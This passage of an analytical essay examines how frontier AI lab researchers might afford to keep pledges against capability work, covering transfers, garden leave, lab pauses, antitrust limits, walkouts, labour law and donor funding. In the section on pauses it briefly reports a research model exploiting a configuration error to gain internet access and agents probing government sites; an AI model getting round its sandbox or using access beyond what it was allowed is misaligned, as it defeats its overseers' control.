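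Transfers fail when the employer has no work that the employee will accept. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, worked in a foundry until his employer closed it and moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He quit because every remaining department made weapons. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits. Frontier labs have safety teams that researchers could transfer to, but those jobs may not last. OpenAI disbanded one of its safety teams in 2024.

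Pay that is equal on the day of the transfer may also become unequal later. If the lab bases later stock grants on how much someone improved its models, a safety researcher will fall behind within a few years. A signer would need a promise that covers future grants as well as the existing one.

### Terms for people who leave

A lab can promise researchers who would rather leave that it will never cancel their vested stock, which OpenAI's 2024 exit terms had appeared to threaten. It can also let former employees sell shares on the same terms as current ones and give them longer to exercise their options. In 2015, when 90 days was standard, Pinterest gave departing employees with at least two years' service seven years to exercise theirs. These promises cost shareholders little but protect only what a person has already earned.

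Exit terms can restrict speech as well. Google's contracts bar DeepMind researchers for life from criticising the company. Liguori was prepared to lose her job, but in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) she says the risk of "being sued by Google is different". In early November, after she had spoken out anyway, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Steinhorn reports that Google is looking at amending the contracts. Until it does, people who leave must rely on the company's assurance. A researcher who must stay silent also loses the publicity that can make a resignation worthwhile.

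### Garden leave

Some labs already pay departing researchers not to work for competitors. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-compete terms of six months, or up to a year for some senior researchers, and paying them during that time, an arrangement called garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that desperate staff asked him every week how to escape the terms. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

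DeepMind wanted to keep its researchers from joining rivals, and any restraint on capability work was a side effect. But a lab could offer the same payment to researchers who leave and promise to do no capability work anywhere. It might even profit from this, because it loses more when a researcher joins a rival than when they leave the field. For the same reason, it could sensibly pay something to encourage researchers to move to universities.

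How much this helps a pledge-keeper depends on whether their stock keeps vesting during the leave. The table compares four years at a frontier lab on $1.3 million a year with leaving for a job that pays $150,000. The third row assumes a base salary of $400,000, near the top of the range Fore reports for staff software engineers at Anthropic.

| Terms of leaving | Pay over four years | Shortfall against staying |
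|---|---|---|
| Straight to the new job | $0.6m | $4.6m |
| A year's leave on full pay and vesting | $1.75m | $3.45m |
| A year's leave on base salary only | $0.85m | $4.35m |

Even the generous version of garden leave removes only a quarter of the shortfall. A year away may lower later offers as the researcher's knowledge becomes outdated. Garden leave can also keep a researcher from taking a safety job at a rival lab, even though a narrow pledge would allow it.

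The arrangement also works less well in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids most non-compete terms. A lab can keep someone on the payroll but can't stop them from resigning and starting at a competitor the next day.

### Pay that a pledge-breaker would forfeit

An employer can also raise S, the penalty for breaking a pledge. A safety nonprofit might hold back part of each year's pay and release it after four years only if the employee has not taken a capability job. Courts differ on whether such terms are valid. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors. California's courts are much less willing to uphold such terms.

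The employee bears most of the cost of withheld pay, since the money would otherwise have been theirs. If the nonprofit held back $100,000 a year, the penalty S would reach $0.4 million by the end of the fourth year, while the pay gap over the same period would be $4.6 million. A lab could also reimburse the penalty. Companies often compensate senior recruits for bonuses they forfeit by moving, and $0.4 million would be a small addition to a frontier lab's offer.

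### Hiring people who say they would lose money

A lab can try to hire people who care less about money, instead of lowering G for its present staff. This seems to be the purpose of Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero. In the version Fore reports, citing Axios, the stock collapses because the company has abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep people who are committed to its mission when the rewards are so large.

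Anthropic can ask the question with little effort, and candidates give up almost nothing by answering it. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero. Others may be less frank. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews, and a coach can presumably guess what the company wants to hear. Even candidates who answer sincerely don't yet own the stock, and their views may change once they do.

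Staff who passed this test would probably accept a decision by Anthropic to stop, but keeping a pledge means stopping while the company carries on. Someone could be willing to lose a fortune on the chief executive's orders and still think that individual researchers should not refuse work on their own judgment.

Employers could learn more about recruits' intentions by offering them a choice that involves money. The online shoe retailer Zappos became known for offering new employees a few thousand dollars to quit, so those who stayed had turned down cash. No frontier lab is known to offer a similar choice, but one could let recruits take a smaller stock grant in return for a guaranteed right to move to safety work on full pay. The smaller grant would mostly attract recruits who thought they might use that right, since those who never expected to use it would take the larger grant.

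### A pause on full pay

When a whole company stops training, researchers who have pledged to avoid capability work can keep their pledge without leaving their jobs. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve how models behave, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

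OpenAI does not appear to have cut anyone's pay, and stock presumably kept vesting. Employees could not get ahead by doing the paused work or take it over from a colleague. Within the company, G and r were therefore both close to zero for that work, although rival labs carried on. The pauses covered only some training, so someone keeping a strict pledge might still have had other capability work to refuse.

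Shareholders pay for a pause, and idle chips cost them more than idle staff. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, eleven days of staff pay come to about $200 million and eleven days of infrastructure to about $1.2 billion, or $600 million if half of the infrastructure goes to research. A company can recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan that September because it was short of capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

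Eleven days is too short to show what would happen in a year-long pause. Salaries could continue, but most pay at these companies is stock, and investors would probably mark it down. If an OpenAI employee's $1.5 million in annual stock compensation lost half its value, the employee would be $750,000 worse off even with no cut in salary. Researchers who wanted to keep training models would find it easier to leave, because the unvested stock they forfeited would be worth less. A long pause could therefore drive away staff who had made no pledge.

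OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It lifted both pauses once it was satisfied with its safeguards, so researchers keeping a pledge were spared the decision about whether to do capability work for only a few weeks.

### Why a lab hesitates to slow down alone

Competition limits all these measures, especially a pause. The lab that stops bears all the losses, while rivals can catch up and recruit its staff. *Pacing the Frontier* cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single lab could slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

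Anthropic describes a problem slightly different from a prisoner's dilemma. In a June 2026 report, it argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would gain by racing even if its competitors had stopped, so verification would not help. If Anthropic really would pause, it needs proof that the others have paused, and inspections could provide that.

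The company's public statements can't settle whether it would. Its prospectus, filed that October, leaves the directors some legal room to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company won't pace the frontier on its own. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, as one might expect of a document written to sell shares.

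Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other labs were doing. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that commitment, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. A researcher who joined because of the commitment had no contractual claim when the company dropped it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab can pause briefly without falling behind its competitors. It launched GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses, and Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic, which did not pause, struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. This is weak evidence, since the two companies differed in many other ways. But if a lab can stop much of its most advanced training for eleven days, it can surely let a few dozen people change teams.

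### Why labs cannot agree on hiring or pay

If competition is the obstacle, the labs might try to remove it by agreeing either not to hire anyone who had broken a restraint pledge or to cap what they pay capability researchers. A cap of $500,000 would cut the annual pay gap from $1.15 million to $0.35 million, which is less than the $0.5 million that P and R were worth to the signer in the first section's example. That signer would then keep the pledge even with r at 1.

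Both agreements would almost certainly be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and companies that recruit the same researchers are competitors in hiring even if they sell different products. In 2016 the Justice Department announced it would treat bare agreements to fix pay or not to hire each other's staff as crimes. It lost most of its early trials, but in 2025 it won its first jury conviction for fixing wages, in a case about home-care nurses in Las Vegas.

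From about 2005, Google and several other Silicon Valley companies agreed not to recruit from one another. Steve Jobs of Apple warned Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one person from a particular Apple team "means war". Six companies settled with the Justice Department in 2010 and promised to stop. About 64,000 employees then sued. A judge rejected a first settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low, and in 2015 she approved one for $415 million, or about $6,500 per employee before legal fees. The employees' expert had estimated their total losses at about $3 billion.

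Those companies wanted to keep staff and hold down costs, whereas labs backing a pledge could cite public safety. American courts are unlikely to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and dangerous construction. The court ruled that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. A pay cap would also look self-interested, because at Anthropic alone it would move at least $4 billion a year from employees to the company.

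A court will look more favourably on a narrow hiring restriction that two companies genuinely need for a joint project, such as a temporary promise not to recruit the staff they lend each other. Each lab may also decide for itself not to hire pledge-breakers. This would give researchers slightly more reason to keep their pledges, but the lab would be turning away people its rivals could still hire.

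### The 2026 lawsuit and the proposed waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The week before, Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had talked with OpenAI's staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

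The case looks weak if it depends on public statements alone. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own to show an agreement, and these companies did not behave alike. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious about letting executives discuss pauses with competitors.

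Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has argued that safety work does not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department's answer does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, so only a waiver with a basis in law would protect the labs from them.

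An antitrust waiver for safety talks might let the labs agree on when to pause, and staff could then keep their pledges at full pay during the pause. The waiver probably wouldn't cover hiring or wages. Researchers would have good reason to oppose one that did, since it would let employers agree with each other to pay them less, whether or not they had signed a pledge.

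## Conditional pledges and outside funding for signers

Researchers who want to slow capability work could agree among themselves to stop, without waiting for their employers to agree on a pause. US antitrust law bars labs from fixing pay together but largely exempts employees who act jointly in a labour dispute. Each researcher would still lose pay and perhaps a job, so whether they stop depends largely on how many others do and on whether anyone outside the labs helps cover the loss.

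### How the proposed pledge would work

The May 2026 LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* gives the most detailed plan for such an agreement. It proposes first asking lab employees in a survey whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough people found some version acceptable, organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures.

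Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed too. The post does not specify N or K. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could walk away by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by leaving work without permission, or by coming to work but doing only safety projects.

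Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would publish the names only if the pledge took effect. Until then, the website would show a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org A". The public could see how many researchers were prepared to stop, and signers would have some warning as the counts approached the threshold N.

### What a threshold changes

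Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

The signer from the first section values the harm of a year's capability work at $1 million and thinks others would do 80 percent of it anyway. By these estimates, stopping alone for three months would avert $50,000 of harm. If the lab stopped their pay and vesting in the meantime, they would lose about $325,000, so on those figures it makes no sense to stop alone.

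Now suppose the pledge takes effect only once 100 people at each of seven labs have signed. If there are still too few signers after this person signs, nobody stops and the signature costs nothing. If theirs is the last signature needed, 700 people stop, which averts harm worth $35 million even if others do 80 percent of the work those people would have done. If the pledge already had enough signers, one more signer averts only another $50,000 of harm and still loses $325,000.

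Let q be the chance that this signature is the last one needed, and t the chance that the pledge would take effect without it. Signing is worthwhile if

q × ($35m − $0.325m) > t × ($0.325m − $0.05m)

This holds whenever q is more than about 1/126 of t. So the replaceability argument can fail under a threshold even when r, the replaced share, is high, because a signer can weigh one person's loss against what 700 people achieve together. The calculation assumes that the signer cares about all the harm the group averts and trusts the other 699 to keep their pledges.

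The threshold probably also lowers r. Labs replace experienced staff largely by hiring from each other, which gets harder if people at every lab stop at once, and three months is too short to train many newcomers.

Once the pledge takes effect, each signer again has reason to keep it only if the benefits of doing so outweigh the loss. Their own absence averts only $50,000 of harm. If the discomfort of breaking their word (P) is $300,000 and the loss of reputation (R) is $200,000, their reasons to keep the pledge total $550,000, compared with $325,000 in lost pay. If the names stayed secret, R would be close to zero and the total would be $350,000, which is barely enough. If the lab fired people for stopping, the loss could easily exceed a million dollars, and this signer would stay at work.

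### Cheap signatures

A promise that will probably never take effect is easy to make. If a signer sees a 1 percent chance of having to give up $325,000, the expected cost of signing is $3,250. The post's author hoped the public counts would show a willingness to make sacrifices, but they would show little while the number of signers was far below N.

Signers might then withdraw as the counts rose. The post suggests letting people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, particularly if they leave their lab. An unlimited right to revoke would make the early counts nearly meaningless, so organisers might end that right once every lab had reached, say, 80 percent of N.

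In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if too few people sign. People then gain by signing even if they expect the effort to fail. For a restraint pledge, the payment would attract more researchers who had no intention of stopping capability work.

Requiring N signers at every lab also lets the least willing workforce keep the pledge from taking effect. When *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the signatures, although hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI had signed. If an appeal that cost nothing to sign attracted almost nobody at one lab, a costly pledge there looks hopeless. Organisers could require signers at only some labs, but then the others would continue capability work.

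### Bonuses for people who stay

Researchers who keep working become more valuable when their colleagues leave. Anthropic spends about $5 billion a quarter on research infrastructure, if half of its infrastructure spending goes to research. If 100 signers stopped work for three months and this wasted 5 percent of the $5 billion, the company would lose $250 million. It could therefore offer each signer up to $2.5 million to come back, or divide the same money among people who agree to cover the missing work.

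Promotions could be just as tempting. When a project's leader leaves, someone has to take over and may keep the post. A researcher who expects the pledge to succeed without them therefore has a selfish reason not to sign, in addition to the pay they would lose. Signers could reduce this temptation by keeping N close to the number of people they think will sign, so that few can assume the pledge will go ahead without them.

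### Proving who has signed

The organisers would have to check, without alerting employers, that signers worked at the labs. The post's author could not think of a risk-free way to do this, since even a message to a work email address can expose a signer. The opening survey has the same problem, and it would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, which would require a university or similar partner.

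Employees have reason to be careful even when they post anonymously. Netflix fired a worker over a post on Blind, where verified employees discuss their jobs anonymously, according to Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Lawfully Fired Link-Leaking Worker, NLRB Lawyers Say* (2026). Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board considered the firing lawful because the post linked to confidential information. A pledge website would need no such links, but Netflix evidently identified an anonymous author.

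Organisers could encrypt the names and divide the key among several trustees, so that none could read the list alone. This would protect the stored names, but signers would still have to prove where they worked. The labels on the counts would hide little, because anyone who had seen the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would guess that the largest number belonged to Anthropic.

### Rivals a few months behind

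A stoppage could let labs whose staff had not joined take the lead. The post's only commenter estimated that labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. A shorter stoppage would reduce the lead by less.

How much of its lead a lab loses also depends on how many of its researchers stop work. Tadepalli models how labour and compute drive progress. In this model, if a tenth of a lab's research labour stopped for three months while its compute kept running, progress would slow by 5.6 percent and the lab would lose about five days of progress. If half stopped, it would lose about four weeks. The model treats researchers as interchangeable, so it may underestimate the effect of a walkout by the people who run the largest training runs.

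A small stoppage therefore gives rivals little chance to catch up, but it also does little to slow AI. Its value would come mostly from the attention it attracted. The post's author wanted both to slow the race and to convey urgency to the public and governments, and 700 well-paid people walking out at once might be enough to convey that urgency.

### Whether US law would protect a stoppage

American employees can walk out together without belonging to a union, because the National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act jointly for "mutual aid or protection". *The Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, cites a 1962 case about workers who left because their workplace was too cold. The Supreme Court agreed that their employer could not fire them for leaving. But the act excludes supervisors, which may rule out many of the senior researchers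 whose absence would matter most.

The purpose of a stoppage is a bigger obstacle to legal protection. Gaskins (2026) discusses the Supreme Court's Eastex decision, under which political advocacy can qualify if it advances "employees' interests as employees". Silbermann, in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech*, concludes that walkouts over the social effects of a technology company's business almost certainly fail this test.

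A recent case at Microsoft supports that conclusion. The company fired two employees who had organised a walkout and vigil at its headquarters over the war in Gaza. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NLRB's legal advice division decided that Microsoft had acted lawfully because the protest's connection to workplace concerns was too weak. According to the NLRB memo, the wider campaign had also demanded safety for Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, so adding one workplace demand to a political protest may not be enough to gain legal protection. The memo is advice from agency lawyers, not a board ruling, and the labour lawyer Hugh Murray says in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* that a board under another administration could decide differently.

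Legal protection also depends on whom the stoppage targets. In 2008 the NLRB's general counsel took the position that the act protects a stoppage only if it is aimed at an employer with control over the issue, according to Labor Notes' *Labor Board Limits Political Strikes* (2008). Employers that apply neutral work rules evenly may, for example, discipline people who walk out over national immigration policy (Littler's *Can a Bumper Sticker Get You Bumped?*). The proposed pledge aims both to make researchers' own labs train more slowly and to push Congress into regulating AI. A stoppage for the first aim would meet the general counsel's condition, but one for the second would not.

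Signers who came to work but did only safety projects would be in the weakest legal position. The National Labor Relations Board calls refusing part of one's assigned duties a partial strike, as Landry (2016) explains, and the National Labor Relations Act does not protect it. Strikers must accept losing their pay and risking replacement, according to OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law*. Employees who plan to stop work, return and stop again also lose protection, which would be a problem for a pledge that took effect more than once.

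Researchers could argue that they were protecting their own lives. Duff explains that non-union employees who stop work together in good faith over dangers to their health or safety are protected from dismissal, and need not show that their fear was objectively reasonable. But a court would probably treat a danger to staff and strangers alike as a public issue, as the board's lawyers did with Microsoft, so this protection may not cover researchers who think AI might kill everyone. Objecting to the automation of their own jobs might work better, though nobody seems to have tested either argument.

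Even a lawful strike would put researchers' jobs at risk. Employers cannot fire people for striking over pay or conditions, but can often replace them. However, a lab probably couldn't get a federal court to order its staff back to work. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to allow such an order against dockworkers who would not load ships bound for the Soviet Union, even though their motive was political.

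Signers who walk out of a US lab risk being fired. Approved leave is much safer, but a manager who receives a hundred requests for the same three months can refuse them. A researcher on a work visa who is fired may also have to leave the country.

### What became of the proposal

Nobody appears to have launched the survey or the pledge. The post's author was unable to lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. The one commenter also worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, which would make a walkout pointless. The author replied that labs were still generally thought to need their researchers, but agreed that the researchers' chance to have a major effect might be closing.

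Two months later, *Pacing the Frontier* showed that organisers could reach more than a thousand lab employees, which the author had listed among the hardest practical problems, but it did not ask them to stop work. Autokaam's *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch* reports that some Google DeepMind staff in London were considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold major improvements to products such as Gemini but continue minor updates. Autokaam is an obscure site, so this is weak evidence that anyone had a serious plan. The dispute also concerned military contracts, and the staff involved all worked for the same company.

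### Support from outside the labs

A funder could make it easier for researchers to stop by covering some of what they would lose. The simplest method is a living grant, paid to someone who has left a lab and not yet found other work. At $150,000 a year each, supporting 700 people through a three-month stoppage would cost about $26 million. The funder could promise the money on the same condition as the pledge, so it would spend nothing unless the stoppage happened.

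Unions have long paid striking members from strike funds. The United Auto Workers paid strikers $500 a week in 2023, which over a full year would be $26,000, or 2 percent of a typical lab researcher's pay. Even a payment that small could matter to a new employee with a mortgage and no vested stock.

Legal funds would probably do more per dollar. A lab might fire signers or threaten to sue them for speaking out, and one test case could clarify the law for everyone else. Some researchers could afford three months without pay but not a long legal dispute, and they might be persuaded to sign if they knew someone else would pay for a lawyer.

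Retraining grants suit researchers who know how to make models more capable but want to study something else, such as how models work internally. A grant could pay for six months of supervised work, which might give the researcher something to show a new employer. Visa holders would usually also need an employer to sponsor them.

Funders could also provide compute, though they cannot buy access to unreleased models. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, 16 H100 chips cost about $350,000 a year and can hold the largest open-weight models. A lab researcher might give up a similar amount, $325,000 a year, for better research conditions, if Stern's finding about biologists applies to AI. A shared cluster would cost less per researcher, because few people run experiments all day.

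### Deposit contracts

Signers can also use a deposit contract, in which they hand over their own money and lose it if they break their commitment. The deposit raises S, the penalty in the keeping condition.

The best-known test of the idea is *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), in which a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered the contract to randomly chosen smokers. Those who accepted opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and most could add to it when a collector visited each week. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

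Of the 781 people who received the offer, 83 (11 percent) signed. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 66 percent of them failed to quit. But in a surprise test a year after the offer, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, whose pass rate was between 9 and 15 percent. The bank had settled all the accounts six months earlier, so nobody stood to lose money on the surprise test.

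It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the deposits. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that the collectors' visits may also have helped. In the largest round, 18.1 percent of people who declined the contract and took the later test passed it, compared with 13.7 percent of the control group and 23.7 percent of those who signed. Too few people signed for their success to explain the whole difference between those offered the contract and the control group. Either the offer itself encouraged some people to quit or chance exaggerated the effect. Two of the three economists also had ties to stickK, a company that sells commitment contracts online.

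If AI researchers accepted deposit contracts at the same rate, about 130 of the 1,171 people behind *Pacing the Frontier* would sign one. A deposit of a fifth of a month's pay at a frontier lab would be roughly $22,000. The signer in the first section's example was $450,000 short of keeping the pledge at r = 0.8, so a deposit of that size would make hardly any difference.

A funder could make breaking a pledge more expensive by matching the signer's deposit. If each put in $225,000, and the signer received the full amount only after keeping the pledge for the agreed time, a breach would cost the signer $450,000. Few people without vested stock could afford the deposit. In California, where courts dislike contracts that penalise people for taking a job, the funder's bonus would probably be legally safer than the forfeited deposit.

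A deposit contract also needs a clear test of whether the signer has kept the pledge. Anyone can check whether a signer has joined OpenAI, but judging whether a project at a lab counts as capability work would require evidence that the lab keeps secret. Contracts for smokers did not have this problem of definition, because it is clear what counts as a cigarette.

### The cost of replacing lab pay

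Closing the whole pay gap would cost $1.15 million a year per signer. One of the cheaper options in the table, a $300,000 supplement, would raise a $150,000 salary to $450,000, the top of METR's advertised range in 2025.

| Yearly support per person | 100 people | 1,171 people |
|---|---|---|
| $26,000, union strike pay | $2.6m | $30m |
| $150,000 living grant | $15m | $176m |
| $300,000 salary supplement | $30m | $351m |
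| $1.15m, the full gap | $115m | $1.35bn |

Philanthropy for AI safety could not easily cover the bottom row. Coefficient Giving, a main funder of AI safety, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that also include global health and animal welfare, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That averages about $670 million a year, half the cost of full pay for 1,171 people. In a 2023 overview of the field, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 12 percent of the funder's grants had gone to AI safety. The same share of $670 million is about $80 million a year, less than the cost of replacing lab pay for 100 people. The share may well have risen since, and other donors have entered the field.

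*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) estimates that the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Full pay for 1,171 people would use 1.2 percent of the founders' sum each year. To fund that pay indefinitely at a 4 percent return, donors would need to set aside about $34 billion.

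Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The amounts also change with the share price. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the founders' pledges about three weeks before the listing, using the latest private share price. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money.

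Employees have a further incentive to give because Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff. But many will use donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. These funds have no yearly payout requirement, and US tax rules effectively prevent them from paying individuals. The money would have to reach signers through a charity, which would need to show that it was serving the public and not just enriching some already well-paid people.

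### What partial replacement can cover

A modest supplement does more good per dollar than full replacement. In the section on pay, raising the outside salary to $450,000 cut the pull of a lab job from 1.35 to 0.80 for a researcher with $1 million in savings. That raise takes 26 percent of the money needed for full replacement and removes about 41 percent of the pull. It also prevents most real hardship, since a family can live well on $450,000 almost anywhere.

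The researcher still gives up the chance to become rich. Replacing the average Anthropic employee's restricted stock units, worth about $16 million at the offer price, would cost as much as covering the full pay gap for 14 years. Unlike a cash grant, shares in a lab can also triple in value.

Partial support therefore best suits people who want to keep a pledge but can't afford a long gap between jobs, such as recent hires and staff without much vested stock. Someone who already has $40 million wouldn't need it to leave, and it wouldn't persuade someone whose main goal is to make that much.

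### Paying people who would have stayed away

Many applicants for such funding would never have done capability work. If 80 of 100 recipients would have stayed away anyway, spending $115 million a year to replace everyone's full compensation changes the behaviour of only 20 people, at $5.75 million each. If other researchers would do 80 percent of the work those 20 gave up, removing one researcher's output for a year costs nearly $29 million.

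Payments can still have an effect when many recipients would have complied without them. In a two-year trial in Uganda, Seema Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) paid forest owners in randomly chosen villages not to cut down trees. Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in those villages and by 9.1 percent in the others. The programme surely paid for some trees that nobody would have felled, yet it more than halved the loss. However, paying AI researchers would cost more, and checking whether they kept a pledge would be harder than measuring tree cover by satellite.

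A funder could limit the waste by supporting only people who leave a capability job or can show a written offer. But this would reward researchers for obtaining offers they did not want, and some might train for capability work to be paid to avoid it. Accepting only people who were employed at a frontier lab before the scheme was announced would prevent others from joining one to qualify. This rule would exclude students who turn down their first lab job, even though they often have the least money.

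Paying people for useful work would be safer than paying them to stay away from harmful work. A charity that hires former lab staff to do safety research gets the research even if all of them would have left anyway. It can also reject applicants who offer nothing except a threat to do harmful work. This is close to ordinary grant-making, with a higher salary for those who sign a pledge.

### When labs hire replacements

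Outside money does not stop a lab from filling the vacant posts. The scheme would also become more expensive if many people left. With the elasticities used earlier, lab pay rises by about 14 percent when a tenth of researchers withdraw, which increases the pay gap from $1.15 million to $1.33 million a year.

Funders could concentrate on specialists who are hard to replace, but labs pay those people the most. A short stoppage is a better use of limited funds than a long one because it gives labs little time to recruit replacements. Three months of full lab pay for 700 people would cost $228 million, and the living grants would cost about a ninth of that. Neither would cause much delay if only a small share of researchers took part, so a funder would mainly be paying for the political effect.

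### Donors whose money comes from lab shares

The people best able to pay signers are shareholders in the companies the signers would leave. If a walkout reduced Anthropic's value, it would also reduce the wealth of its founders and staff, including the money they plan to give away. Even those who sincerely support restraint may therefore find reasons to fund something else.

Their interests would also differ between labs. An Anthropic shareholder who paid OpenAI's researchers to stop would be weakening a competitor, whatever the motive. Those researchers would have good reason to distrust the offer, and a court might examine it. A fund could avoid the worst of these problems by offering every lab's staff the same terms and paying no one until Anthropic's own employees had signed in similar numbers.

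Giving shares away does not fully remove the conflict of interest. AsiaOne reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are behind Coefficient Giving, moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. But a nonprofit that keeps the shares has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Gerut (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Anthropic's founders can keep control of the company even after donating most of their wealth.

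Donors could remove the financial part of the conflict by selling their shares and giving the cash to a fund with independent trustees. A walkout would not reduce the fund's value if it held no lab stock. Lock-ups prevent most Anthropic employees from selling before spring, and those who expect the price to rise will be reluctant even then. Donors who still work at a lab would also be paying other people to leave jobs like their own.
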